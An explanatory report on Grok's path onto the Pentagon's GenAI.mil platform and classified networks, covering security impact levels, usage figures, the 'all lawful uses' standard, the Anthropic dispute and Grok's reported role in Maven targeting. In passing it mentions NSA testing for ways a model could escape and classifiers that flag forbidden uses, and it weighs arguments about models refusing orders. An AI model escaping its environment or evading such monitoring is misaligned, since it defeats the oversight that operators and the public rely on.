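# Grok on Pentagon networks and the GenAI.mil platform

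## What GenAI.mil is and how a commercial model gets onto it

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's internal website where staff can use commercial AI models, including Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January 2026 that Grok would join the site that month, but it arrived on 31 August. The Pentagon separately agreed with SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, to put its AI on classified networks. Whether anyone vetted the model properly is still in dispute.

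### The 2025 contracts

xAI's route to the site began with a contract. On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office in charge of bringing AI into the department, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, put each contract at up to $200 million. The four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security missions, meaning software that works through a chain of steps towards a goal, where a plain chatbot answers one request at a time. The Pentagon did not name the missions. It had earlier shown interest in intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection, and Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, spoke of warfighting, intelligence and business systems in one breath. After the award xAI introduced Grok for Government,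 the version it sells to US agencies.

A chat website for the whole workforce differs from agents for particular missions, but by early 2026 DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* had traced the new platform to the July contracts, describing them as deals that would give most personnel access to the four companies' models. The armed services already had their own chatbots, including NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage, under rules that varied by service.

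### The launch and its reception

The site opened on 9 December 2025 with a single model, Google's Gemini for Government. The launch release from the War Department (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the research and engineering office. Anyone with a common access card (the department's identity card) and a connection to its unclassified network could log in. That covered more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) quotes the email in which Hegseth told them all to log in, learn the tool and use it immediately, and said AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

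Users can chat with the model, upload files and ask questions about them, run longer research tasks and save their conversations, according to CDO Magazine (2026). In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, said it lets users build an agent for unclassified work by describing it in ordinary language. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving its search engine for some 50,000 defense policy documents onto the site.

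A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" introduced staff to the platform, and early reactions were mixed. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. An infantry corporal had already used the site to write standard operating procedures for his company and was pleased with the result. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for. Others asked where their prompts went, who could read them, and whether the companies would train commercial models on them. Google did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions.

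The Pentagon had promised free courses and posted a link to online material, but people who spoke to DefenseScoop had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide a week after launch. The lack of training mattered most for Gemini's use of Google Search before it answers, which the launch release presents as a way to make its output reliable. One defense official objected that the setting was on by default, drew on web pages nobody in the department controlled, and was "catastrophic for accuracy"; an untrained user would not know to switch it off. A search can stop a model from inventing an answer, but it can also supply a bad page. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in remarks that DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reported.

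### Impact Levels

The Pentagon described all the tools on the site as certified for "Impact Level 5", or IL5. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, sets out the scale in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A level reflects how sensitive the data in a cloud service are and how much harm would follow if someone leaked them, altered them or cut off access.

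An important category is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is information the government creates or holds that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect. The table also names two networks, NIPRNet, which carries the department's unclassified traffic, and SIPRNet, which carries its Secret traffic.

| Level | What it permits | Usual connection | Security baseline |
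|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and some low-sensitivity internal information that is not CUI | Internet | Moderate |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | NIPRNet | Moderate, plus Pentagon controls |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet | High, plus Pentagon controls |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet | High, plus controls for classified data |

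The numbers skip 1 and 3 because DISA years ago merged those levels into levels 2 and 4, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported at the time. "Moderate" and "High" are baselines in FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud services.

Press coverage of the Pentagon's classified agreements also mentions an "Impact Level 7". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) uses the label for an environment that holds highly restricted data. DISA's published guide has no such level. The volume for Pentagon users of cloud services, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and both it and its companion volume leave missions above Secret to other policies. A later release, from December 2025, still has four levels, according to Knox Systems' vendor page *DoD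 Cloud Computing SRG*. IL7 probably refers to networks above Secret, but outsiders cannot look up its requirements as they can for IL5.

A commercial service needs two approvals. The first is a "provisional authorization" from DISA, which makes the service eligible to hold Pentagon data at a given level. For levels 4 to 6, some part of the Pentagon must first sponsor the service. An outside assessor with FedRAMP accreditation then tests it against the required controls, DISA's assessors review the findings and write up the overall risk, and a DISA official decides whether to grant the authorization. The second approval is an "authority to operate" from the office that wants to use the service, whose authorising official must accept the risk to that office's data. If the department designates a service for everyone, one authority to operate can cover all its components. In its launch release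 for Gemini, the Pentagon reported the IL5 certification but did not name the official who accepted the risk.

DISA authorizes individual services, not companies, so clearance for Grok for Government does not extend to the public chatbot on X. A service that runs in another company's cloud inherits that cloud's protections but still needs its own authorization. DISA must also review any change in a provider's ownership, with six months' notice. This rule would apply to xAI's move into SpaceX only if a Grok service held or was seeking an authorization at the time.

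This process can take months. In February 2026, the Pentagon announced its plan to add ChatGPT (War Department, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). ChatGPT appeared on the platform on 31 August, the same day as Grok. Tucker attributed the wait to "months of security testing" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

Security testing here means testing the service. The guide covers encryption, the separation of Pentagon data from other customers' data, the screening of the provider's staff, penetration testing (hired attempts to break in), supply-chain risk and incident handling. It has no chapter on whether a language model's answers are accurate, biased or easy to manipulate, so a service could qualify for IL5 even if its model gave poor advice. The certificate is therefore far more relevant to the worry about leaks than to the corporal's warning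 to proofread everything.

Suppose an officer has three documents to summarise. The first, a public notice about a road closure near a base, needs only IL2 and can go on a service open to anyone on the internet. The officer may also put it into GenAI.mil, since a higher level can hold less sensitive data. The second, a contract file marked as CUI, belongs on a service at IL4 or IL5, reached through NIPRNet. The officials responsible for the information decide which level it needs, and GenAI.mil meets both. The third, a Secret operations plan, needs an IL6 service on SIPRNet. Pasting even a paragraph of it into GenAI.mil would put classified information on an unclassified system.

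Even at IL5, the site is not open to all unclassified data. DefenseScoop reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon had barred users from uploading personal data. Such a ban would ordinarily cover health records, but the reported rule did not name them. DISA also warns that some kinds of CUI may need further assessment, for privacy or other reasons, before they go onto an authorised IL4 service.

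### How many people use it

Officials have given several user counts that do not all measure the same thing, and even the starting point is unclear. Michael said in June 2026 that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025. His deputy, James Mazol, used the same number in September but dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier than Michael had, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). In both accounts, the 80,000 were people using older tools before GenAI.mil existed, so the figure does not count the site's first users.

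From then on, the clearest figures count the people who have used the site at least once. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it had reached 1.1 million "unique users" by 2 February 2026. By then the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all adopted the platform, and the Navy had made it mandatory, so the early growth reflects orders as well as enthusiasm. The total passed 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.6 million by 23 June, according to the CDAO. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it near 1.7 million on 2 July. Three weeks after Grok arrived, Mazol still put it at 1.7 million, out of three million personnel, Harper reported.

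In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* called them daily users. This is very unlikely to be right. The CDAO's larger figure from the same month counts everyone who had ever used the site, and the number of prompts also suggests fewer daily users. In May CDO Magazine relayed an official tally of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since launch, which is roughly 350,000 prompts a day, or about 480,000 counting only weekdays. Use was presumably heavier by June than in the first weeks, but 1.5 million daily users would have sent at least three times that weekday average even if each person typed only one prompt a day.

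Mazol's estimate from 22 September is more believable. He said about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had used the site were "power users" who used generative AI "pretty much every day". Those power users are around one in six of the workforce.

The latest count is the hardest to reconcile with the others. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the all-time total Mazol had given two days before. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since the 1.7 million figure had been circulating since early July, and the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT may have attracted new people. The two officials may also have been counting different things. Without a published definition of a "user", it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

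No official has published a usage figure for Grok alone. Google's Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil until 31 August, so every total up to that date counts only Gemini use. The September totals do not show how many people have tried Grok.

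## Grok's path from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil

### The December agreement

On 22 December 2025, thirteen days after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon agreed with xAI to add Grok models to the site, with a first deployment planned for "early 2026". In its release *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Department of War promised that all three million military and civilian staff would be able to use Grok at IL5, the level for sensitive unclassified information. It said staff would also get "real-time global insights" from X, Elon Musk's social network, giving them a "decisive information advantage". X is an appealing source because witnesses to an explosion or a troop movement often post about it before news agencies report it.

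xAI had a larger project in mind. In a statement that Fox News quoted, the company said it would supply "government-optimized foundation models to support classified operational workloads". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.) The Pentagon's own release covered only unclassified work.

### Hegseth's speech at SpaceX

Hegseth gave a firmer date on 12 January 2026. With Musk hosting him at Starbase, the SpaceX site in South Texas, he announced that Grok "will go live later this month", according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He also promised the world's leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network throughout our department". He gave no date for this beyond "very soon" and did not explain how any model would be cleared for secret data. Grok was then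 facing an international outcry over sexualised fake images. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about it, according to an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public as *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*.

Hegseth also wanted to open up the military's data. He complained that too much of it sat in separate databases that "operators, engineers and industry" couldn't see, and gave every service and component 30 days to send the CDAO a catalogue of its data. Officials who refused a request for data would have to justify the refusal to Emil Michael within seven days. The deputy secretary could reassign or dismiss people who kept blocking access, or withhold their funding. The same rules would apply to intelligence data.

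None of this gave Grok any military data. A catalogue lists what data exist and how to reach them, and Hegseth spoke of making "all appropriate data" available for AI in general, without naming a supplier. Still, his mention of industry suggests that he expected companies to work with some of the data.

He then redefined "responsible AI" as AI that is accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", and said the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT…*, explained that his target was Anthropic, which wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The remark had little to do with the website he was promoting. In August, Pentagon and OpenAI officials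 told Tucker that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat at all.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The speech introduced the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo from Hegseth dated 9 January. The memo (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. Several concern combat, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil is also on the list and is meant to give all three million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". The site handles only unclassified work, as it did at the time of the memo and when Grok arrived.

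Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the CDAO to arrange a schedule with suppliers under which staff can have the newest models "within 30 days of public release". This is weaker than a deadline for suppliers because the order is addressed to a Pentagon office. Hegseth also made the 30-day target "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", which puts pressure on suppliers because a company that cannot keep up should be at a disadvantage when the Pentagon next buys models. He attached no penalty to a missed target, and the reference to future purchases seems not to affect the July 2025 contracts.

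Hegseth argues for speed because he expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. Commercial models are improving very quickly, so a force that fields an old one loses part of its lead. Troops also learn what a model is good for by using it, and the side that gathers their feedback in days can push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

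His premises are reasonable, but they do not support his conclusion, because he estimates neither risk and applies the same trade-off to every use. A model that misreads a list of spare parts wastes an afternoon of someone's time, but people may die if it misreads a list of targets, so a month of extra testing seems justified for that use.

In the strategy, Hegseth also says the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including authorities to operate, certification, and test and evaluation (the checks that a system performs as required). A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any non-statutory requirement. The Biden administration had also pushed national security agencies to use more advanced AI, but its 2024 framework prohibited some applications, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. The Associated Press could not establish whether those prohibitions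 still applied.

On paper, the Pentagon had a reason to hurry Grok onto GenAI.mil and a board that could remove obstacles to the launch. The Pentagon did not mention any waiver when it finally launched the model.

### The wait until August

Grok did not launch on GenAI.mil in January. It launched on 31 August, as MeriTalk reported, 231 days after the speech and 252 days after the agreement. In the meantime, several news outlets reported that Grok was already on the platform.

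The December announcement probably started the confusion about when Grok joined GenAI.mil. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported that the site had added Grok "three days before Christmas", which is the date of the agreement. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) was also imprecise, describing the company as "joining the other frontier AI labs" on the site when only Google had a model there. An article from the same month on the website of JTNC, a Pentagon networking office, correctly described Gemini as available and Grok as still to come.

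Axios made a broader claim on 19 February, when *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as available in the military's unclassified systems. The outlet repeated this four days later in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). On 27 February, the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future".

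Both accounts could be true, because Axios did not name GenAI.mil. Some Pentagon office may have been using Grok on another unclassified system, much as OpenAI already had a pilot programme with the CDAO. But Axios gave no example, and its list included ChatGPT, which had not reached GenAI.mil either. The claim was wrong about GenAI.mil, because Parnell, speaking for the department that runs the site, said he looked forward to Grok's launch there.

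The launch expected in the "very near future" took another six months. On 16 June, Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026) still listed xAI's models among the announced plans. That same week, it emerged that the military was already using Grok elsewhere, before most Pentagon staff had access to it. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, had stated under oath that a "Grok Gov Model" was in use in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, according to the AFP report in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

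The Pentagon has not publicly explained the delay. The closest thing to an explanation is the account Tucker obtained of how any advanced model is prepared for the site, a process that a former defense official involved in the tests called "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, track users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. While DISA builds this separate environment, the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

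ChatGPT's timetable suggests that this work accounts for much of the wait. OpenAI and the Pentagon began preparing a version for CUI in February, and an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July. It launched on 31 August, the same day as Grok and 203 days after its own announcement. Grok's wait was seven weeks longer. The extra time may reflect a problem with Grok, but the Pentagon may also have held back one finished product to announce both together.

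The delay may have other explanations. SpaceX bought xAI in February, which may have set off DISA's ownership review, and officials in several parts of the government had raised concerns about Grok's safety. No published account connects either the purchase or these concerns to the delay. Neither xAI nor SpaceX responded when DefenseScoop asked for comment on launch day, according to its article *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

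Hegseth's January date was probably unrealistic. If work on Grok began with the December agreement, he allowed about 40 days for a job that took more than six months with ChatGPT.

### What the Pentagon launched

The Department of War's launch release lists three reasoning modes, Auto, Fast and Expert, but does not define them. The names suggest that Fast answers at once, Expert works through a problem for longer, and Auto picks between them. The release also advertises "deep-thinking inference". Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, and a "deep-thinking" model presumably uses more computation to do so.

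Staff can also customise workspaces, continue projects across sessions, and write reusable "playbooks" that "capture and scale institutional knowledge". A playbook seems to be a stored method for a recurring task, which would be useful in an organisation where people change posts every few years.

The Pentagon gave two examples of how Grok could be used, market research by acquisition staff and supply chain management by logisticians. Market research means finding out, before a purchase, which companies sell a product and on what terms. An officer buying generators might have Grok compare suppliers, then save the steps as a playbook for whoever buys water pumps the next year. This is ordinary office work, and ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT that launched the same day, offers much the same capabilities through its files, projects and custom GPTs.

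Officials justified having several similar products as a way of "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. Lopez added in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Extra opinions help only where the models make different mistakes. Staff can also take free training on all three products, live or on demand, which addresses one of the complaints from December.

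What the Pentagon advertised in August differs in several ways from what it had promised eight months before:

| | December 2025 release | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | xAI | Starshield AI |
| Product | xAI for Government, based on the Grok family | Grok for Government |
| Availability | "Early 2026" | Live that day |
| Data level | IL5 | IL5 |
| Real-time information from X | Promised | Not mentioned |
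| Other features | None named | Reasoning modes, workspaces, projects, playbooks |
| Uses | "Daily workflows" | Acquisition research, supply chains |

It is not publicly known whether Grok on GenAI.mil has a feed from X. The supplier, which calls itself SpaceXSI on its government sales page, lists "real-time search" there as a capability. That could mean searching X or the wider web, and the page does not show what the Pentagon switched on. IL5 does not seem to rule out a live feed, because Gemini uses Google Search on the same site. OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT Mil is more cautious. A person familiar with the company's work told DefenseScoop that the tool would have an "Offline Search capability" that can be refreshed with new information.

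Grok probably launched without the feed. The Pentagon had called the feed a decisive advantage in December and had good reason to advertise it in August if it worked. The evidence is thin, though, because the August release is only four paragraphs long and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced any change to Grok on the site between then and early December 2026.

The release also omits the version of Grok that staff are using, so outsiders cannot check whether it meets the 30-day target. ChatGPT Mil seems to have missed that target. DefenseScoop reported that it opened with a 5.4 model when OpenAI's latest was 5.6. According to Defense One, federal employees could already use ChatGPT 5.4 through Amazon's cloud by mid-June, eleven weeks before ChatGPT Mil opened.

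### From xAI to Starshield AI

The supplier's name changed because of a merger. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, bringing Grok, X, Musk's rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service under one company, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* explained. Gizmodo (2026) reported that xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July.

In August, the Pentagon credited Grok for Government to "Starshield AI" instead of using either name, and neither it nor the company seems to have explained why. The name most likely comes from Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite network, which *What is Starshield?* (Jones, 2026) discusses alongside the better-known Starlink. SpaceX was presumably extending its satellite brand, which its military customers already knew, to AI.

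The model is still a version of Grok. DefenseScoop describes it as an xAI model adapted for federal use, and Quiroz-Gutierrez names SpaceXAI as the company that runs Grok. It is less clear whether Starshield AI is a separate company or only a label. The answer would show who now holds the contract that xAI won in July 2025 and who is responsible to DISA for the service's security.

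## The terms for using Grok on classified networks

The August launch covered only unclassified work. To use Grok on secret material, the Pentagon needed a separate security authorization at Impact Level 6 or above and a separate agreement with xAI about how the military could use the model. It reached that agreement in February, six months before Grok appeared on GenAI.mil.

### The February agreement

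On 23 February 2026 a defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed a deal for the military to use Grok in classified systems. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits set by the supplier.

Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. US forces had used it, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, in the raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic would not accept the "all lawful uses" standard, and the Pentagon was threatening to drop the company. News of xAI's deal came the day before Hegseth was due to give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum.

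Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to drop both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. DefenseScoop reported that the dispute also ended a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

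Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split over the resulting designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation that violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). The government was likely to fight her ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*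 that the court would agree. A win for Anthropic would not undo xAI's deal, as even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

### What the standard changes

Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the agreement, so outsiders have to work from the "all lawful uses" standard. A customer who uses a product in a way the supplier's contract prohibits breaks the contract, even if the use is legal. Under the "all lawful uses" standard, legality is the only test, and the Pentagon's own lawyers apply it first. A court could overrule them, but only if somebody learned of a classified use, sued over it and persuaded a judge to hear the case. xAI could also object, but it may be unable to see how the military uses Grok on a classified network.

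Several limits remain. They differ in how easily the government can change them:

| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Courts, by reinterpreting it, or a constitutional amendment |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the military for domestic law enforcement | Congress |
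| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect and handle information | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |
| A supplier's own prohibitions | Whatever the contract names | The supplier and the Pentagon together |

The standard removes only the supplier's own prohibitions. Losing them matters most for autonomous weapons, which few laws restrict. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no statute bans the military from using such weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators retain "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

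Commanders who wanted Grok to choose targets for a swarm of drones, with nobody approving each target, would have to put the weapon through the directive's testing and review. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out using Claude this way, however well the weapon performed.

Grok might not comply with every request that the agreement allows. xAI could train it to refuse some of them, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon would accept that.

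### How OpenAI's agreement compares

OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the text, which allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". This is the same basic standard that xAI accepted, but OpenAI added restrictions.

The restriction on weapons adds little to existing rules, because it bars the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its terms. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing weapons, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy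 in general, without a date.

OpenAI's terms on surveillance are stronger. At first they ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentional" weakens this ban, since analysts may pick up Americans' data while looking for something else.

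OpenAI also kept technical control of its models. It runs them only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and maintains its own safety software, including programs called classifiers that flag forbidden uses. Security-cleared OpenAI staff work alongside the government. These arrangements give the company some chance of noticing a breach itself, rather than relying on the Pentagon's word as it would with a contract alone. Cloud-only deployment does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, though OpenAI argues that it does. A drone with a data link could, in principle, take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

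xAI has announced nothing comparable. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but it is not publicly known whether xAI, which had already signed, took them up.

### The arguments over the standard

The Pentagon's main argument is that a model with limits built in by its supplier might refuse an order or stop working in the middle of a combat operation. The appeals court majority took this concern seriously, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The Pentagon also considers some of the prohibitions unnecessary. According to OpenAI, defense officials said in negotiations that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

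Another argument for the standard is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has much say over a company's terms of service. Planning would also be hard for a military that relied on several suppliers, each with its own list of banned missions.

The reliability argument is good against software that can refuse orders, but weaker against a written ban on two named uses. The ban could interrupt service only if the supplier enforced it by blocking requests or withdrawing the service, and the parties could agree in advance on how much notice the supplier had to give.

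Critics reply that obeying the law is not enough when the law predates these tools. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups, argued this in a court brief about the Anthropic case. They described how much sensitive data the Pentagon and other agencies hold and how AI could use it to invade privacy, chill speech and profile people unfairly. Warren added that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

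The main worry is scale. An agency that buys the location records of millions of phones has always lacked the analysts to follow everyone in them. A model could go through all the records, link each phone to a home and a workplace, and list everyone who attended a particular protest. If buying the data was legal, the "all lawful uses" standard gives the supplier no separate ground for objecting to the analysis.

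Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because, in Amodei's words, leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This could change as models improve, whereas Anthropic objects to domestic surveillance on principle.

The critics have the better case on surveillance. If the Pentagon already considers the practice illegal, it gives up little by accepting a written ban, and it agreed to one with OpenAI within days of Anthropic's refusal. The choice is harder on weapons. A supplier's permanent ban could become outdated, but Directive 3000.09 is a weak substitute because the department it restrains can rewrite it.

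Suppliers may also find it harder to insist on their own limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is a party to the case, but other companies have now seen that they can lose far more than one contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

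### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a wider group of companies. The final list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* has eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon named seven that morning and added Oracle later in the day. SpaceX was on the list as xAI's new owner, though the Pentagon did not mention Grok by name.

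The companies are to provide resources for deploying their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not explain whether this meant the same as "all lawful uses", or whether SpaceX's agreement replaced the one xAI had signed in February. The companies do different work. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud services, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Warren noted that Reflection, a start-up, had not yet publicly released a model.

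Officials presented the agreements as protection against dependence on a single supplier, a real concern after months in which Claude had been the only option. Warren cited a New York Times report that defense officials also hoped to use the deals as leverage to push Anthropic to drop its objections. The agreements brought Hegseth closer to fulfilling his January promise to put leading models on every classified network, but they only gave the companies permission and did not show that any model was running.

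### Whether Grok is running on classified networks

The best evidence came from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, accusing it of running them without the required permits. On 15 June the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the military needed Grok. It attached the sworn declaration in which Stanley, the head of the CDAO, disclosed Grok's use in Maven.

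Stanley called Grok one of only four proprietary models that can support national security work, according to the Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). In a passage The Debrief quoted, he also described xAI as "one of just three enterprise providers equipped to sustain mission-critical operations" on Secret and Top Secret networks. He attributed the small number to the "enormous resources required for initial certification".

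That suggests xAI had done much of the technical work by June, but "equipped to" is weaker than saying Grok was installed on both kinds of network. His count also shows that permission can come well before installation. Eight companies had classified agreements in May, but six weeks later Stanley counted only three providers that could do the work. Some of the eight may never have planned to supply their own model, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

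The evidence of use is stronger, because Stanley described Grok as part of a working targeting programme. Targeting normally involves classified data, so Grok was very likely running on at least one classified network by mid-June. Stanley listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among the missions Grok supported. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a further list that includes military planning, writing reports, forecasting supply needs, personnel management and medical supply lines. Stanley's list does not show which of the other tasks involved classified data, or how often anyone used Grok for them.

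Stanley's best-known claim is about the war with Iran. The Justice Department told the court that Grok, through Maven, had made it possible for US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Stanley, as quoted by The Debrief, credits "MSS frontier workflows", meaning processes in Maven's software that use advanced AI models. He then calls the result a testament to the Grok Gov Model. The government's lawyers credited Grok instead of the workflows, which made Grok's role sound more direct.

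The distinction matters because Grok was not the only model involved. The bombing began on 28 February, five days after news of xAI's agreement. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Space War reported that in March the government acknowledged it was still using Claude for the war. Novara Media's *US Military Used Musk’s Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* pointed out that Stanley gave no dates for Grok's use. If his 96 hours were the first four days of the war, engineers would have had about a week to get Grok working inside a targeting system, which seems too short for it to have done most of the work. If he meant a later period, Grok could have contributed much more.

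The filing does not support the claim in some headlines that Grok launched the missiles. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that the government had not described Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. A model in Maven might summarise intelligence or rank possible targets while people decide what to strike, but Stanley's quoted statements do not make Grok's exact role clear.

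Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, since he was helping to defend the power supply of the company that makes it. In a statement published by the NAACP, a lawyer at Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, dismissed the national security argument as an attempt to shield wealthy companies from environmental law. Stanley made his claims under oath, which is a good reason to believe Grok was in Maven, but his praise for its performance deserves less weight.

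### Grok as a replacement for Claude

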